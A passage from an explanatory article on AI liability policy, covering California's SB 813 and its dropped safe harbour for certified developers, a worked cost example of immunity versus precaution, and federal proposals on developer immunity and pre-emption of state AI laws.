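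The committee's analysis gives the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars. The company notices serious safety problems but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. Under that version, the family couldn't have held the company or the software's developer liable. A business would also have had a reason not to look for problems, since ignorance would help it show that it hadn't intended harm.

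McNerney agreed in April 2025 to replace the defence with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care, which a victim could rebut with evidence. The legislature later removed the presumption too, as the successive versions of the bill in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed what remained of the bill.

The enacted law creates no safe harbour. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", but developers don't have to hire one. An organisation may accept payment from the company it assesses, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, the fact that an audit was done under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A jury can therefore treat the audit as a sign of care and still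 find the developer negligent.

American courts usually treat compliance with a safety regulation the same way, so the provision probably changes little. It also refers to having an audit, not to passing one. If the auditor found serious faults and the developer didn't fix them, the victim's lawyer, rather than the developer's, would want the jury to hear about the audit. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the framework as voluntary and says it takes effect on 1 January, but the state must first write the criteria and approve the organisations.

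### Does a safe harbour buy safety?

The case for a safe harbour is strongest when a developer would otherwise take no precaution because few victims recover damages. Suppose the same $500 million accident is subject to strict liability and 30% of victims recover their losses. Without the precaution, the company expects to pay $6 million in damages. With it, the company expects to pay $6.5 million, made up of $5 million for the precaution and $1.5 million in damages, so it does not take the precaution. If the precaution also earned full immunity, the company would pay only $5 million and would take it. Expected harm would then fall from $20 million to $5 million. Even without compensation, victims would be better off on average, because their expected uncompensated losses would fall from $14 million to $5 million.

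The example works only if between a quarter and a third of victims would recover damages. Below a quarter, the company would expect to pay less than $5 million without the precaution and wouldn't bother with the safe harbour. Above a third, it would take the precaution anyway, and immunity would only shift the remaining losses to victims. Under a voluntary safe harbour, developers will spend no more on extra precautions than the immunity is worth to them. Immunity may be worth more than the expected damages it removes if developers fear that juries will make mistakes, because they also value certainty.

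The argument against granting immunity to certified developers is that they would save nothing in damages by reducing the remaining risk, like a company that has already met the standard of care under negligence. The California committee's analysis warns of a "check-the-box" approach in which developers do no more than the certifier's standard requires. This is a serious problem for AI because a standard written before a model exists may not cover the way that model fails.

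Certifiers might also compete for customers by requiring less of developers. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this, and the state could withdraw a careless certifier's authority. But that would typically happen after the harm, and the victims would still have no claim. The Consumer Attorneys of California, a group of lawyers who represent victims, argued that courts can already take good standards into account and should be free to disregard bad ones. The enacted law largely follows that view. It preserves developers' incentive to do more than the standard requires, but gives them only a weak reason to seek an audit.

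A legislature could choose a middle option, such as removing punitive damages for certified developers while leaving compensation intact, or ending the protection when a company learns of a new danger and doesn't act. The second option would depend on records and whistleblowers, because without them the company would be tempted to avoid learning about dangers.

### Immunity and pre-emption in Congress

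Congress could protect developers more directly. In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act, which would shield a developer from liability when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer makes a mistake with its AI. The developer would have to publish technical information about the model and would lose the protection if it was reckless. The bill has not become law. It would encourage disclosure, but a patient might have a claim only against her doctor, who can't inspect or repair the model.

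The other possibility is federal pre-emption, in which federal law would override state law. The Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. In a framework published in March 2026, the White House asked Congress to pre-empt state AI laws. Congress had not enacted the framework as of July, when the AI policy database AGORA recorded a copy in its entry *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

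The wording of any such law would affect whether victims could still sue. A narrow law could replace Illinois's audits and leave negligence claims untouched. A broader one might also end many lawsuits, because courts sometimes treat a damages award as a form of state regulation. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device barred a patient from suing under state law over its design. But a federal agency had examined that device before anyone could sell it. If Congress barred claims against AI developers without creating a comparable review, nothing would replace the lawsuits.

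Illinois's first compulsory audits don't begin until 2028, so Congress could still cancel them before any auditor has carried one out.
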